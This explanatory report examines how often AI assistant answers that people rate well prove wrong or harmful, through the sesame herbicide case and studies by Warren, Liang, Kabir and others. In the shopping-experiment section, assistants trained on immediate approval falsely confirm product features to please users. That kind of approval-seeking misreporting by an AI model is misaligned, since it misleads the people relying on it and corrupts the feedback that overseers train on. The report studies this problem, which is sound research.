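# How often well-rated assistant answers later prove wrong or harmful

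## What is being measured: ratings, correctness and consequences

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT, that answers questions in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, which is software that has learned to write from huge quantities of text. People judge its answers by clicking a thumbs-up, picking the better of two replies, filling in a satisfaction score, or simply doing what the answer recommends. They usually do this before anyone has checked whether the answer is true. Developers use these judgments to compare assistants and train new ones, so it matters in practice how often well-liked answers turn out to be wrong or harmful. Researchers in several fields have studied this question, using different terms.

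A farming case from 2026 illustrates most of the problem. On 10 July, a 67-year-old farmer named Wu, in the Chinese province of Anhui, asked an AI app how to rid his sesame of weeds and pests. The app produced a complete plan for spraying by drone, and Wu followed it exactly. The next day, the seedlings on his 10 hectares began to die. The Star's *AI pest control advice destroys farmer’s entire sesame crop* (2026) put the loss at about 150,000 yuan. Technicians who inspected the fields blamed fomesafen, one of the herbicides in the plan. Fomesafen kills broadleaf weeds, and sesame is also a broadleaf plant, as TechRadar notes in *Farmer ends up killing 25 acres of his crops after trusting AI*.

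Wu was sceptical of the app at first. In the fullest account, 凤凰网's *安徽67岁农民误信AI喷错除草剂，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎* (2026), he explains that he had used it for over a year to ask when to spray and fertilize, and that its earlier answers had been fairly thorough. He eventually came to follow it completely. Small print at the top of the conversation warned that the output might be wrong and needed checking, but Wu had never noticed it. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, nobody has publicly confirmed which product or model he used.

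### Rating, correctness, consequence

Wu clearly approved of the plan, though he never gave it a score. If the app had asked him for a rating on 10 July, he would presumably have given a good one. That would have been a *rating at reading time*, meaning a score, vote or thumbs-up that someone gives an answer before checking it or acting on it.

Correctness, unlike a rating, depends on how the answer compares with a *reference standard*, such as a clinical guideline, a test suite, a statute or a panel of experts. For Wu's plan, the standard would be what an agronomist allows on sesame, and the plan fails it whether or not anybody sprays. The standard also has to fit the question, because an answer recommending fomesafen could be correct for a farmer growing a different crop. A local pesticide dealer described it as a soybean herbicide, and a technician added that some other crops can tolerate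 it if the sprayer aims at the weeds and never covers the whole field.

The consequences of an answer depend on what the reader does next and on the stakes. If Wu had rung the dealer before acting, the same wrong answer would have led only to a phone call. Consequences can also take a long time to appear. Sesame seedlings wilt overnight, but the 60-year-old man in Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* had been consuming sodium bromide he bought online and developed bromism, a syndrome of chronic overexposure. A score collected at the end of a chat could not have reflected that harm. A *rating in hindsight*, which the same person gives the same answer after learning whether it was right or how it turned out, can capture some of these consequences if someone goes back and asks.

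Wu complained that the answer lacked a warning, and said that one sentence telling him to be careful would have prevented the loss. This is an *error of omission*, in which the answer leaves out something the reader needed rather than stating something false. It is hard for readers to mark an answer down for such an error, because they would need the knowledge they were asking for to notice what is missing.

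### The arithmetic

Suppose that every answer in a batch is either right or wrong by some standard, and that a reader either approves it or does not. Three rates then describe the situation:

- *e*, the error rate: the share of all answers that are wrong.
- *f*, the missed-error rate: the share of wrong answers that readers accept as right or fail to fault.
- *t*, the approval rate of correct answers: the share of correct answers that readers approve.

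The quantity in this report's title is a fourth one, the *well-rated error share*: of the answers readers approved, the share that are wrong. Wrong answers that win approval make up *ef* of the batch. Correct answers that win approval make up (1 − *e*)*t*. So

**well-rated error share = ef / (ef + (1 − e)t)**

Here is the formula at work on 1,000 answers, with invented rates.

| e | f | t | Wrong and approved | Correct and approved | Well-rated error share |
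|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 120 | 640 | 15.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 300 | 400 | 42.9% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 160 | 640 | 20.0% |

Between the top two rows the readers are identical and only the assistant gets worse, yet the share nearly triples. In the bottom row the assistant is as good as in the top one, but its mistakes are more convincing. The share there equals the error rate exactly, and this is no accident. Written as odds, the formula becomes

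**odds that an approved answer is wrong = (e / (1 − e)) × (f / t)**

The evidence that readers' approval provides about correctness depends only on the ratio *f*/*t*. When the ratio is 1, readers approve wrong answers as readily as right ones, so their approval carries no information. Approval is some evidence that an answer is correct when the ratio is below 1, and evidence that it is wrong when the ratio is above 1.

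Real readers can accept wrong answers almost as often as right ones. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, measured the well-rated error share directly and called it "false trust". They showed high-school graduates DeepSeek R1's answers to problems from India's engineering entrance exam, which most participants could not solve, and paid a bonus for each correct verdict. Every participant saw four right answers and four wrong ones, so *e* was 0.5. Participants who saw no explanation accepted 54.2% of the wrong answers and 60.4% of the right ones. The formula gives 0.542 / (0.542 + 0.604), or 47.3%, which matches the paper's figure and is only slightly below the 50% expected from accepting answers at random.

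Palod and colleagues deliberately made half the answers wrong, because false trust is rare when a model is nearly always right. The 47.3% is therefore not an estimate for ordinary use. With the same *f* and *t*, the share would fall to 4.5% for an assistant that errs 5% of the time.

Their data also show that the share can mislead on its own. Another group saw each answer with an explanation arguing that it was correct. These participants accepted more of the wrong answers (58.0%), but their acceptance of right answers rose further, to 74.0%, so the well-rated error share *fell* to 43.9% even though more errors got through. With 25 people in each group, the four-point rise in *f* could well be chance, but the same rates in a larger sample would lower the share in the same way. Anyone worried about harm should look at *f*, or at the product *ef*, as well as at the share.

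The 4.5% above assumes that readers judge a reliable assistant just as they judge an unreliable one. That is probably false, because people learn from an assistant's record. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants talked with assistants set up to be helpful, mixed or unhelpful, and got feedback after each round. The helpful assistant persuaded 80% of the participants who disagreed with it in the first round and 95% in the fourth. For the unhelpful one, the share fell from 56% to 35%, then rose to 61% on a final question, where people were less sure of their own answers. *Learning to Trust* (2026) measures *t* and *f* directly, as "hit rate" and "false alarm rate", and found that both improved with practice.

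This kind of learning can make people more likely to approve a rare error, because a good record gives them reason to approve whatever comes next. A low *e* can therefore raise *f*. Wu's year of satisfactory answers had this effect.

### Why one kind of study is not enough

In an *audit*, experts mark assistants' answers to a fixed set of questions to find *e*, the share that are wrong. Suppose *e* is 20%. If readers approve 80% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, the well-rated error share is 3%. If they approve 90% of the wrong ones instead, it is 22%. The well-rated error share cannot exceed *e* as long as readers approve correct answers at least as often as wrong ones, but an audit does not measure whether they do.

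A preference study, by contrast, measures how often people approve of answers, *ef* + (1 − *e*)*t*, but not how much of that approval goes to wrong answers. In the top row of the table, readers approve 76% of answers. They would also approve 76% if half the answers were wrong, *f* were 0.72 and *t* were 0.8, but the well-rated error share would then be 47.4% instead of 15.8%. Head-to-head votes give even less information, because the winner may be the better of two wrong answers.

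The two results together don't establish what share of well-rated answers are wrong. Even if both came from the same batch, an error rate of 20% and an approval rate of 76% would be compatible with anywhere from zero to 26% of the approved answers being wrong. Finding the actual share requires matching each answer's rating with its verdict.

For any such match, the researcher must also decide where "well rated" begins on a five-point scale, and moving that line changes both *f* and *t*. The researcher also needs a separate error rate for harmful answers, because many wrong answers would hurt nobody and some incomplete ones would do serious harm.

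### How ratings become a training signal

The gap between approval and correctness matters more because developers use ratings to train models, not just to track their performance. *Preference-based training* means training a model to produce answers that get higher ratings from people or from a model of people's judgments. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

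The classic method of training an assistant on ratings starts with a model that has already learned to imitate good answers. Raters see two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. The developers use many such choices to fit a second model, the reward model, which assigns each answer a number *r*. In the usual formulation, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + exp(*r*(B) − *r*(A))), so a larger gap in reward means a more confident prediction. The developers then adjust the assistant so that its answers earn higher rewards. A later method, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and trains the assistant on the pairs themselves. Neither method checks correctness separately, so it affects training only as far as raters detect it and care about it.

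At the invented rates of *e* = 0.2, *f* = 0.6 and *t* = 0.8, readers approve 76% of answers. Approval would rise to 80% if training eliminated every error. It would also rise to 80% if training eliminated no errors but made the wrong answers as convincing as the right ones, so a training signal based only on approval would be the same in both cases.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a small version of this. They trained two copies of Llama-3-8B as shopping assistants, one on feedback given straight after the conversation and the other on feedback given after a simulated outcome. Then 200 people used one or the other to shop for a product that had to meet a requirement, such as a screen with 8K resolution. Only the assistant could see the full product table. Shoppers rated the service out of 5, learned whether anything they had bought met the requirement, and rated it again.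 The researchers separately scored the outcome as −1 if the product failed the requirement, 0 if the shopper bought nothing, and up to 1 if the product was suitable, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable one.

| Training feedback | Rating at reading time | Rating in hindsight | Outcome score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 |
| After simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 |

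The two assistants' answers looked equally good when users read them, but one assistant left its users, on average, worse off than if they had bought nothing. The experiment used a small model in an artificial shop, and a language model replaced the human raters during training, so the size of the effect is weak evidence of how large it would be in commercial assistants. There is a separate dispute over how much commercial assistants' errors come from approval-seeking, a learned tendency to please at the expense of truth.

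The human-rater recipe no longer fully describes how assistants are trained. Liang and colleagues trace it through papers from 2017 to 2022, by Christiano, Stiennon, Ouyang and others. Developers have since added AI graders. In Constitutional AI, a method from 2022, a language model compares the answers and its choices train the reward model. Later work found that such feedback performs about as well as human feedback. An AI grader still has its own *f* and *t*. Developers have also added rewards that a program can check, by comparing a mathematical result with the known one or by running code against tests. DeepSeek trained R1 largely this way. A sound checker brings *f* close to zero for whatever it checks, but a program could not have tested Wu's plan on a field of sesame.

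### Where the evidence comes from

Experiments can measure every term in the formula, because the researcher knows which answers are wrong and asks people to judge them. In *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), for example, 5,151 people assessed answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine before and after learning whether the answer was correct. But the experimenter chooses the error rate. Audits measure *e* for real assistants on realistic questions, but ordinary readers don't judge the answers. Records of real use, such as votes, thumbs-up clicks, follow-up surveys and incident reports, involve real readers with something at stake, but seldom include an expert's verdict on the answer. They also record outcomes unevenly. The AI Incident Database, for instance, has an entry for Wu's sesame but none for the spraying plans that worked.

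## Experiments that ask for a rating before and after the truth is revealed

If someone rates an answer, learns whether it was right, and then rates it again, the difference between the two scores shows how far off the first rating was. Warren and colleagues used this method with correct and incorrect versions of chatbot answers they had prepared, and Liang and colleagues used it with their two shopping assistants.

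### One answer, rated twice

Warren and colleagues studied 5,151 American adults from the online panel of the polling company YouGov, all of whom used a chatbot at least once a month. In June 2025, each participant looked at one phone screenshot of a question and a chatbot's answer for at least 30 seconds. They then rated, from 1 to 5, how accurate the answer seemed, how much they would trust the chatbot, and their overall impression of it. The next screen showed the correct answer and whether the chatbot had been right. Participants then rated their trust and overall impression again.

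The wrong answers were badly wrong. The correct advice for a snake plant was to water it sparingly and keep it out of direct sun, and the wrong advice was to water it every day and give it direct sun. For a physics question about the acceleration of a 2 kg block under a force of 4 newtons, the correct answer was 2 metres per second squared, found by dividing force by mass, and the wrong answer was 8, found by multiplying them.

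The medical question was about labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. The correct answer gave a starting dose of 100 mg twice a day and a usual maintenance dose of 200–400 mg twice a day. The incorrect version multiplied both doses by five and raised the most that some patients might need from 2,400 mg a day to 7,400 mg. Both versions ended with the same advice to consult a healthcare professional.

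Before the reveal, perceived accuracy averaged 3.78 for correct answers and 3.63 for incorrect ones. The statistic *d* divides this 0.15-point difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual ratings vary. The standard deviation was about 0.92, so *d* was 0.16. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

If ratings follow a bell curve, *d* also determines the chance that a random reader of the correct version scored it higher than a random reader of the wrong version. A chance of 50% would mean that the ratings were no help in telling the two versions apart.

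| Rating | *d* before | Chance before | *d* after | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the answer | 0.16 | 55% | not asked | not asked |
| Trust in the chatbot | 0.08 | 52% | 1.94 | 91% |
| Overall impression | 0.12 | 53% | 2.40 | 95% |

The important result is how small the values were before the reveal, when participants could judge only from the answer. The large values afterward are not surprising, because participants had just read whether the chatbot was right or wrong and were asked to rate it again with that in mind.

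Among participants who saw some signal of the chatbot's confidence, trust fell by 1.42 points on average when the answer turned out to be wrong, but rose by only 0.45 when it turned out to be right. Most people had already trusted the answer before the truth was revealed, so learning that it was right changed their ratings little.

The published averages and standard deviations allow a rough estimate of *f* and *t*, the shares of wrong and right answers that readers approve. If an accuracy score of 4 or 5 counts as approval and the ratings follow a bell curve, they imply that about 55% of readers approved the wrong answers and 63% approved the right ones. The ratio *f*/*t* is then about 0.88, close to the 0.90 from the exam-problem experiment by Palod and colleagues. At either value, approval is only slight evidence that an answer is correct.

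### What the confidence and source labels did

Many of the screenshots also carried a signal that might have helped participants judge the answer. Some showed a label of high or low confidence, a confidence bubble or a percentage (85% or 30%). Others showed source icons, with or without a sentence about how much the sources agreed. Warren and colleagues assigned these signals at random, so a high- or low-confidence label could appear on either a right or a wrong answer.

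Readers gave answers labeled high-confidence an average accuracy rating of 3.77, and those labeled low-confidence 3.62. The difference between correct and incorrect answers was almost the same size. The two effects appeared to add up independently, so a wrong answer labeled high-confidence would score about the same as a correct one labeled low-confidence. Such labels help readers only if high-confidence answers are more often correct. Otherwise, they can cancel out readers' own slight ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

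Source icons had weaker effects. Answers with icons alone had the highest average accuracy rating, but the difference from the other formats could have been due to chance. Participants trusted these answers slightly more than answers with percentages. All differences in trust between the formats disappeared once participants knew whether the answer was right.

People were more sceptical of the medical answer than of the other two, but they marked down the correct dose about as much as the dangerous one. This scepticism lowers both *f* and *t*, and leaves approval no better as a guide to whether an answer is correct.

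These results may not fully extend to ordinary use. Participants saw a screenshot, so they couldn't ask follow-up questions, and they didn't have to act on the answer by watering a plant or taking a pill. Most people in the team's separate survey said they check chatbot answers at least some of the time, but participants in the experiment had little reason to. The experiment also used only one wrong answer for each of its three topics. Having 5,151 participants makes the averages for those three errors more precise, but doesn't make the errors more representative.

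### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang and colleagues start from the observation that someone who rates advice as soon as they receive it has to guess whether acting on it will turn out well. The assistant's answer can influence that guess.

They make this precise by defining a user's utility as the sum of the rewards that follow the conversation, with later rewards discounted:

**U = Σ γ^t × r(s_t, a_t; θ)**

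Here *s* is the state of the world, *a* is what the user does, θ stands for the user's preferences, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Let EU(*s*, *z*; θ) be the utility to expect from state *s* when the conversation has left the user in state of mind *z*. The two values are then:

- **Foresight value** = the average of EU(*s*, *z*; θ), with *s* drawn from the user's own beliefs, *b*(*s* | *z*).
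- **Hindsight value** = the average of EU(*s*, *z*; θ), with *s* drawn from a separate model of the world, *P*(*s* | *w*), where *w* is the information that model has.

The only difference is where *s* comes from. For example, suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and a purchase counts as +1 if the set has it and −1 if not. If the shopper believes with probability *p* that the set has 8K, the foresight value of buying it is *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1. An assistant that falsely confirms the 8K can move *p* from 0.5 to nearly 1, which raises the foresight value from 0 to nearly 1. The hindsight value is 2*q* − 1, where *q* is the world model's probability that the set has 8K. If the world model doesn't use the conversation as evidence, the assistant's claims don't affect *q*, so the assistant can improve the hindsight value only by getting the shopper to make a better choice.

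An imperfect simulation can still help for the same reason. If the world model is wrong about televisions, the feedback will contain errors, but the assistant gains nothing by misleading the shopper.

Liang and colleagues also prove that longer hindsight brings the feedback closer to the ideal. If rewards at each step vary over a range *R*, a comparison based on *N* steps of hindsight can be off by at most γ^(*N*+1) × *R* / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and *R* = 1, the maximum error is 9 with no hindsight, 1.1 with 20 steps and 0.05 with 50.

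The proof assumes that people judge outcomes soundly once they have seen them, and that late outcomes matter little because they are discounted. It is therefore less reassuring about slow harms like the bromide poisoning, where the important outcome comes late.

### Satisfaction rises while utility falls

To test the theory, Liang and colleagues built an artificial shop with ten kinds of product. Each customer chose among three options, each with a price and eight features. A listing could confirm a feature, rule it out or leave it unspecified. Only the assistant could see the full listings. During training, a larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers, simulated the outcomes and chose which of two shops had given better service.

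The researchers call each customer's outcome score *true utility*. It is −1 for an unsuitable product and 0 for no purchase. For a suitable product, it is the lowest price among the suitable options divided by the price paid.

In one example, a customer needs a television that plays 3D films, and the shop has two, priced at $1,475 and $1,807. Buying the cheaper one scores 1, and buying the more expensive one scores 1,475 / 1,807, or 0.82.

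When the researchers trained Llama-2-7B on immediate feedback, simulated satisfaction rose steadily while true utility fell sharply. The table gives the results, on a scale from −1 to 1, for training with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which uses a reward model, and with direct preference optimization (DPO), which does not.

| Method | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
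| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Simulated hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Simulated hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, and it scores −1. So an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something that failed their requirement, even though satisfaction was close to its maximum.

The sample conversations show one way this happened. In the 3D television example, a third set cost $953, and its listing did not specify whether it played 3D films. A Llama-3-8B assistant trained on immediate feedback said all three sets did, and the customer bought the cheapest. The version trained with hindsight said the listing did not specify this and recommended the $1,475 set.

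The researchers saw the same pattern when they trained Llama-3-8B to recommend restaurants and online courses. Hindsight training still worked when Llama-2-7B simulated the outcomes itself, although true utility under PPO was slightly lower, at 0.12.

Some of the effects carried over to questions unrelated to shopping. On a question-answering test from TrustLLM, a benchmark of language models' trustworthiness, the original Llama-3-8B scored 0.41. Training on immediate feedback in the shop lowered this to 0.38, and hindsight training raised it to 0.52. But on TrustLLM's summarization test, training on immediate feedback raised the score from 0.42 to 0.43.

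Ratings given in hindsight can miss errors of omission, just as ratings at reading time can, because the person still doesn't know what the answer left out. In one example, a customer asked an assistant trained with hindsight for a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The shop had one at $950 and another at $770, but the assistant mentioned only the $950 model, and the customer bought it. In this version of hindsight, customers learned about the product they had bought but not about the others, so this customer would find that the racks adjusted as promised and have no reason to complain.

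### The test with real shoppers

In the human study by Liang and colleagues, 200 shoppers each did one task, half with each assistant. They could ask about the feature they needed or about prices, and the assistant's replies came from a set generated in advance. After giving their second rating, buyers chose whether to keep or return their purchase.

Once shoppers knew the outcome, the average rating fell by 1.09 points for the assistant trained on immediate feedback and barely changed for the one trained on simulated hindsight. Shoppers returned 64% of purchases made with the first assistant and 23% of those made with the second. The researchers counted a return as regret.

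The published averages and standard deviations also imply roughly how many shoppers bought the wrong product, because every true-utility score is −1, 0 or a positive number up to 1. With immediate training, the average was −0.16 and the standard deviation 0.87, which is possible only if between about 47% and 52% of shoppers bought the wrong product. With hindsight training, the same calculation gives 6% to 15%.

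If the drop in ratings came entirely from shoppers with unsuitable products, they each lowered their score by a little over two points. That is close to the 1.85-point fall in overall impression that Warren and colleagues measured after a wrong answer.

Shoppers who gave higher ratings to the assistant trained on hindsight when they first read its answers tended to have better outcomes. For the assistant trained on immediate feedback, there was no significant relationship between the first rating and the outcome. That group had about 100 people, so a weak relationship could have gone undetected, but the result fits the theory's prediction that the first rating becomes less useful as a sign of quality when training rewards whatever raises it.

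The experiment is good evidence that training on immediate approval *can* produce this gap, but there are several reasons to doubt that the gap is as large in products people use. The models were small and the shop was artificial. Liang and colleagues first released the work in January 2025, using Llama models from 2023 and 2024. The shoppers spent no money of their own. The training rewarded satisfaction in one narrow task and had no separate reward for accuracy, so it did not penalize false claims about a television.

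It is also uncertain how well a language model can replace human raters. Liang and colleagues checked this by asking 30 people to compare two shops in each of ten scenarios, and the majority agreed with the model's choice in all ten. That is encouraging, but the result would not be very unusual even if the true rate of agreement were only 75%.

### Replications and related experiments

No one appears to have independently replicated either experiment yet. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) studies how preference-based training affects a model's regard for truth, and includes tests in the same kind of shop. But to test this training, it uses the Llama models that Liang and colleagues had already trained, so it cannot show whether another team's training would produce the same result.

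*Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025) found a similar mismatch in a laboratory study. Participants trusted an extroverted AI adviser more than a conscientious one, although the extroverted one gave worse advice. Nobody then told them which advice was worse, so the study does not show how they would have revised their trust.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* describes the experiment most similar to the before-and-after design. In it, 420 students used an assistant running on GPT-4.5, a model that OpenAI has since withdrawn. The researchers told the assistant to argue either for the right answer to all of the first four questions or for the wrong answer to all four. They also randomly assigned students either to learn the correct answer after every question or never to learn it. On a fifth question, the assistant always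 argued against a correct answer that the student had given. Students were, on average, 95% sure of that answer.

| Students who talked with the assistant | Persuaded after four right answers | Persuaded after four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Learned the truth each time | 67% | 21% |
| Never learned it | 38% | 48% |

The difference in the bottom row is small enough to be chance, so without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not measurably reduce the assistant's influence. Learning the truth did change whether people in this experiment accepted the next piece of advice. This answers a possible objection to the experiment by Warren and colleagues, that people lowered their second ratings only because the questionnaire invited them to.

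The same experiment suggests that static screenshots may understate people's ability to spot mistakes. Some students talked with the assistant, while others saw only a one-line hint naming an answer. On the first four questions, when the assistant disagreed with students who got no feedback, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. The hints persuaded students 25% of the time if right and 32% if wrong, so those students showed no sign of telling good advice from bad.

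But the students already had confident opinions on these questions. In two earlier experiments described in the same paper, the student was unsure about the last question, and the assistant was just as persuasive when it was wrong as when it was right. A conversation helped least when students were unsure, and people usually ask an assistant about things they don't already know.

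## Programming answers compared with Stack Overflow

Programmers can often check an answer by running it, so they ought to be harder to mislead than people asking about plants or medicines. Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Who Answers It Better?*, compared ChatGPT's answers with those on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. The final version appeared at the CHI conference in 2024. The ChatGPT answers came from GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version at the time, so the error rates are out of date, but people still cite the study widely and often misstate its results.

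### Marking 517 answers

The researchers took questions with an accepted human answer from Stack Overflow's public data of March 2023. They then sampled evenly across three features: how many views a question had (the top tenth, the middle or the bottom tenth), whether it was posted before or after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, and whether it was a conceptual, how-to or debugging question. This left 517 questions. They pasted each one into ChatGPT and kept the first reply.

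Two of the researchers marked the replies sentence by sentence, using the accepted answer, official documentation and other online material as the reference standard.

| Quality | What the markers looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Errors of fact, concept, code or terminology | 52% contained errors |
| Consistency | Agreement with the accepted human answer | 78% differed from it |
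| Completeness | Every part of the question and the solution covered | 65% complete |
| Conciseness | No repeated, irrelevant or unneeded material | 77% verbose |

An inconsistent answer could still be correct, since there is often more than one way to fix a bug.

Agreement between the markers was poor at first, with a kappa of 0.45. It rose to 0.83 after they revised their labels, and they then divided the remaining answers between them. The 52% figure is therefore based mostly on answers that were each judged by only one person. An early version of the paper lists 248 correct answers and 259 incorrect ones, which add up to only 507. The 52% figure fits 269 incorrect answers, so 259 is probably a misprint.

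The 52% includes answers with errors in only a few lines as well as answers with errors almost throughout, so it is not the share of answers that were useless. The even sampling also gave obscure and recent questions a lot of weight, and ChatGPT did worse on both. Errors appeared in 58% of its answers to the least-viewed questions and 45% of its answers to the most-viewed.

Over half of the incorrect answers had conceptual errors, such as misunderstanding what the person was asking. Where the code itself was wrong, the usual causes were faulty logic (48%), which can produce a wrong result without an error message, and misused or invented library functions (39%). Only 2% of the code errors were syntax errors, which prevent code from running.

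### Twelve participants, 56 comparisons

For the user study, Kabir and colleagues recruited 11 students and one software engineer. They picked eight of the 517 questions, five that ChatGPT had answered incorrectly and three it had answered correctly. Participants saw ChatGPT's answer and the accepted human answer in the same format, in random order and with their sources hidden. They rated both, chose the one they preferred, guessed which a machine had written, and said which was incorrect, if either was.

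Participants could search the web and read documentation, but couldn't use Stack Overflow or ChatGPT. They had 20 minutes and got through about five questions each, or roughly four minutes per pair of answers. Together they made 56 comparisons.

Participants preferred the human answer 65% of the time and ChatGPT's 35%. On a five-point scale, their correctness ratings averaged 4.41 for the human answers and 3.21 for ChatGPT's. They found the human answers more concise and more useful, and the two about equally complete. But they failed to identify the incorrect answer 39% of the time.

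That missed-error rate is lower than the roughly 55% implied by Warren and colleagues' screenshot experiment. This is unsurprising, because Kabir's participants also saw a good human answer and could look things up. Kabir's paper doesn't report how often participants accepted ChatGPT's correct answers, so the ratio *f*/*t* is unknown.

In interviews afterwards, seven of the 12 participants said that ChatGPT's logical explanations and thorough, readable solutions had made them believe a wrong answer. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, though the researchers found no significant link between expertise in a topic and missed errors. Four liked ChatGPT's polite, well-structured language, and one of them said, "It feels like it's trying to teach me something". Two preferred the casual style of the human answers.

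A separate analysis of 2,000 pairs of answers found the same differences in style. ChatGPT's wording was more formal and confident, and 85% of its answers had a positive tone, compared with 73% of the human ones. Human answers used more language about risk, which the researchers took to mean that these answers warned readers more often about what a solution might do. Readers who like ChatGPT's reassuring tone may therefore be favoring answers that leave out needed warnings.

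Participants were not told which answer came from the machine, but they guessed correctly about 81% of the time, so their opinions of AI could have influenced their choices in either direction.

### Which figures stand

Participants mostly preferred the human answers, choosing ChatGPT's in 35% of comparisons. People often misreport this as evidence that programmers prefer ChatGPT's wrong answers, or that a third of them do, which mistakes a share of comparisons for a share of people.

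Some of the confusion comes from the paper, because the abstract of an early version says that participants preferred ChatGPT's answers 39.34% of the time. That version's results section and the final version both give 34.82% for preference and 39.34% for missed errors.

Two decimal places are too precise for either percentage. The paper gives no counts, and no whole number of comparisons out of 56 produces either figure. Nineteen would be 33.9% and 20 would be 35.7%. The researchers may have averaged the participants' individual percentages or counted some responses separately.

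News reports also repeated that 77% of the ChatGPT answers participants preferred were wrong. This figure is in the paper, and it is the share of well-rated answers that were wrong, if "well rated" means "chosen over the human answer". But participants preferred ChatGPT's answer in 35% of 56 comparisons, which is about 20, so the figure is based on roughly 15 wrong answers out of 20.

The 77% figure also depends heavily on which questions the researchers chose. ChatGPT was wrong on five of the eight, so if participants had judged all eight equally often and picked at random, 62.5% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred would have been wrong. With 20 preferences, the gap between 62.5% and 77% is about three judgments. Everyone also saw the questions in the same order and few can have finished, so wrong answers may have made up more than 62.5% of the ChatGPT answers they judged. The 77% is therefore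 weak evidence that wrong answers appealed to participants more than right ones, and it doesn't show how often the answers people prefer are wrong in ordinary use.

Kabir and colleagues gave GPT-4, the newer paid model, 21 randomly chosen questions that GPT-3.5 had got wrong, and it answered six correctly. If GPT-4 also correctly answered every question that GPT-3.5 had, its error rate on the full set would be about 37%, though the sample is so small that anything from about 25% to 46% is plausible. The researchers did not check whether GPT-4 had introduced new errors.

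### Judging code by reading it

Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, made a larger comparison between programmers' choices and automatic checks. Their 18 developers chose the better of two pieces of code, with three developers judging each pair and the majority deciding. For correctness, the researchers paired a human-written solution with a model's solution that had failed tests. For security, they paired code that a static analyser had flagged with a repaired version. (A static analyser is a program that scans code for known problems without running it.)

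The published scores give half credit when the developers reached no clear choice. Removing that credit gives the following results:

| What the developers judged | Chose the better code | No clear choice | Chose the worse code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 75.5% | 18.8% | 5.7% |
| Efficiency | 69.6% | 10.6% | 19.8% |
| Security | 22.7% | 73.9% | 3.4% |

The developers rarely preferred code that failed the tests. They spent almost seven minutes on each correctness pair, and some said they could check correctness by testing the code by hand. The researchers had also stripped out the comments, partly because a model's comments can make faulty code seem correct. These conditions removed much of what had persuaded Kabir's participants.

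On security, however, the developers judged the vulnerable code to be as secure as the repaired version in most pairs, and none reported low confidence. A vulnerability may have no visible effect until somebody exploits it, so a programmer can run vulnerable code, get the expected output, and approve it.

Programmers also have trouble judging the checks that models write. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 Python programmers to assess assertions, which are lines of code that raise an error if a program's result breaks a stated condition. The experiment was recent, but the assertions came from older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

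In one example from the paper, a function should report whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than some threshold. The assertion meant to check it ignores pairs of equal numbers, so it raises a false alarm when the same number appears twice and the function correctly reports a close pair. It also checks nothing when the function reports no close pair, so it misses any wrong answer of that kind.

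Participants approved 74% of the correct assertions (*t* = 0.74) and 51% of the incorrect ones (*f* = 0.51). Half the assertions were wrong by design, so about 41% of those that participants approved were wrong. The ratio *f*/*t* was 0.69, which makes their approval better evidence than that of the chatbot users in the screenshot experiment, but still not strong evidence. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether the assertion was right or wrong.

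Plain-language explanations did not help overall. Poor explanations raised confidence from 3.99 (with no explanation) to 4.25, and led to less accurate judgments than good ones. If a programmer approves a bad assertion, the test built on it may give false reassurance about the code.

### Voting after seeing the code run

More recent voting sites let people see what a program does before they choose. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes one that operated for five months from February 2025, with ten models that included o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The site ran both models' code and showed the results side by side. Voters could try the programs, such as games or web pages, and edit the code before choosing a winner, a tie or "both bad". The researchers kept 4,731 votes from conversations of at least two turns in which the code had run.

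They then asked 15 AI models to predict these votes, once from the code alone and once with the output as well. Thirteen did better with the output. GPT-4o, for example, went from 54.6% to 63.8%. This suggests that voters were responding to things hard to see in the code, such as a broken page layout. But the study had no comparison group of people who voted without running the code, and it didn't run hidden tests on the winning programs, so it doesn't show how often well-rated programs were wrong.

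*SWE-IF* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared user ratings of 31 models, rather than of single answers, with how often each model's code passed functional tests and how often it followed instructions about style, documentation and similar matters. The ratings came from LMArena, a site where visitors vote between two anonymous answers, and were based on more than 800,000 votes about coding.

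A mixture of the scores for following instructions and passing tests matched the ratings better than either score alone. The instruction score tracked the models' rank order more closely on practical programming tasks, while the test score did so on contest problems. So users' votes depend partly on whether the code works, but also on other things they reasonably want.

Those other things can reduce correctness. When the researchers added five such instructions one at a time to practical tasks, the models' pass rates fell by an average of 9.3% from their starting level, even though none of the instructions asked for any change in what the code did.

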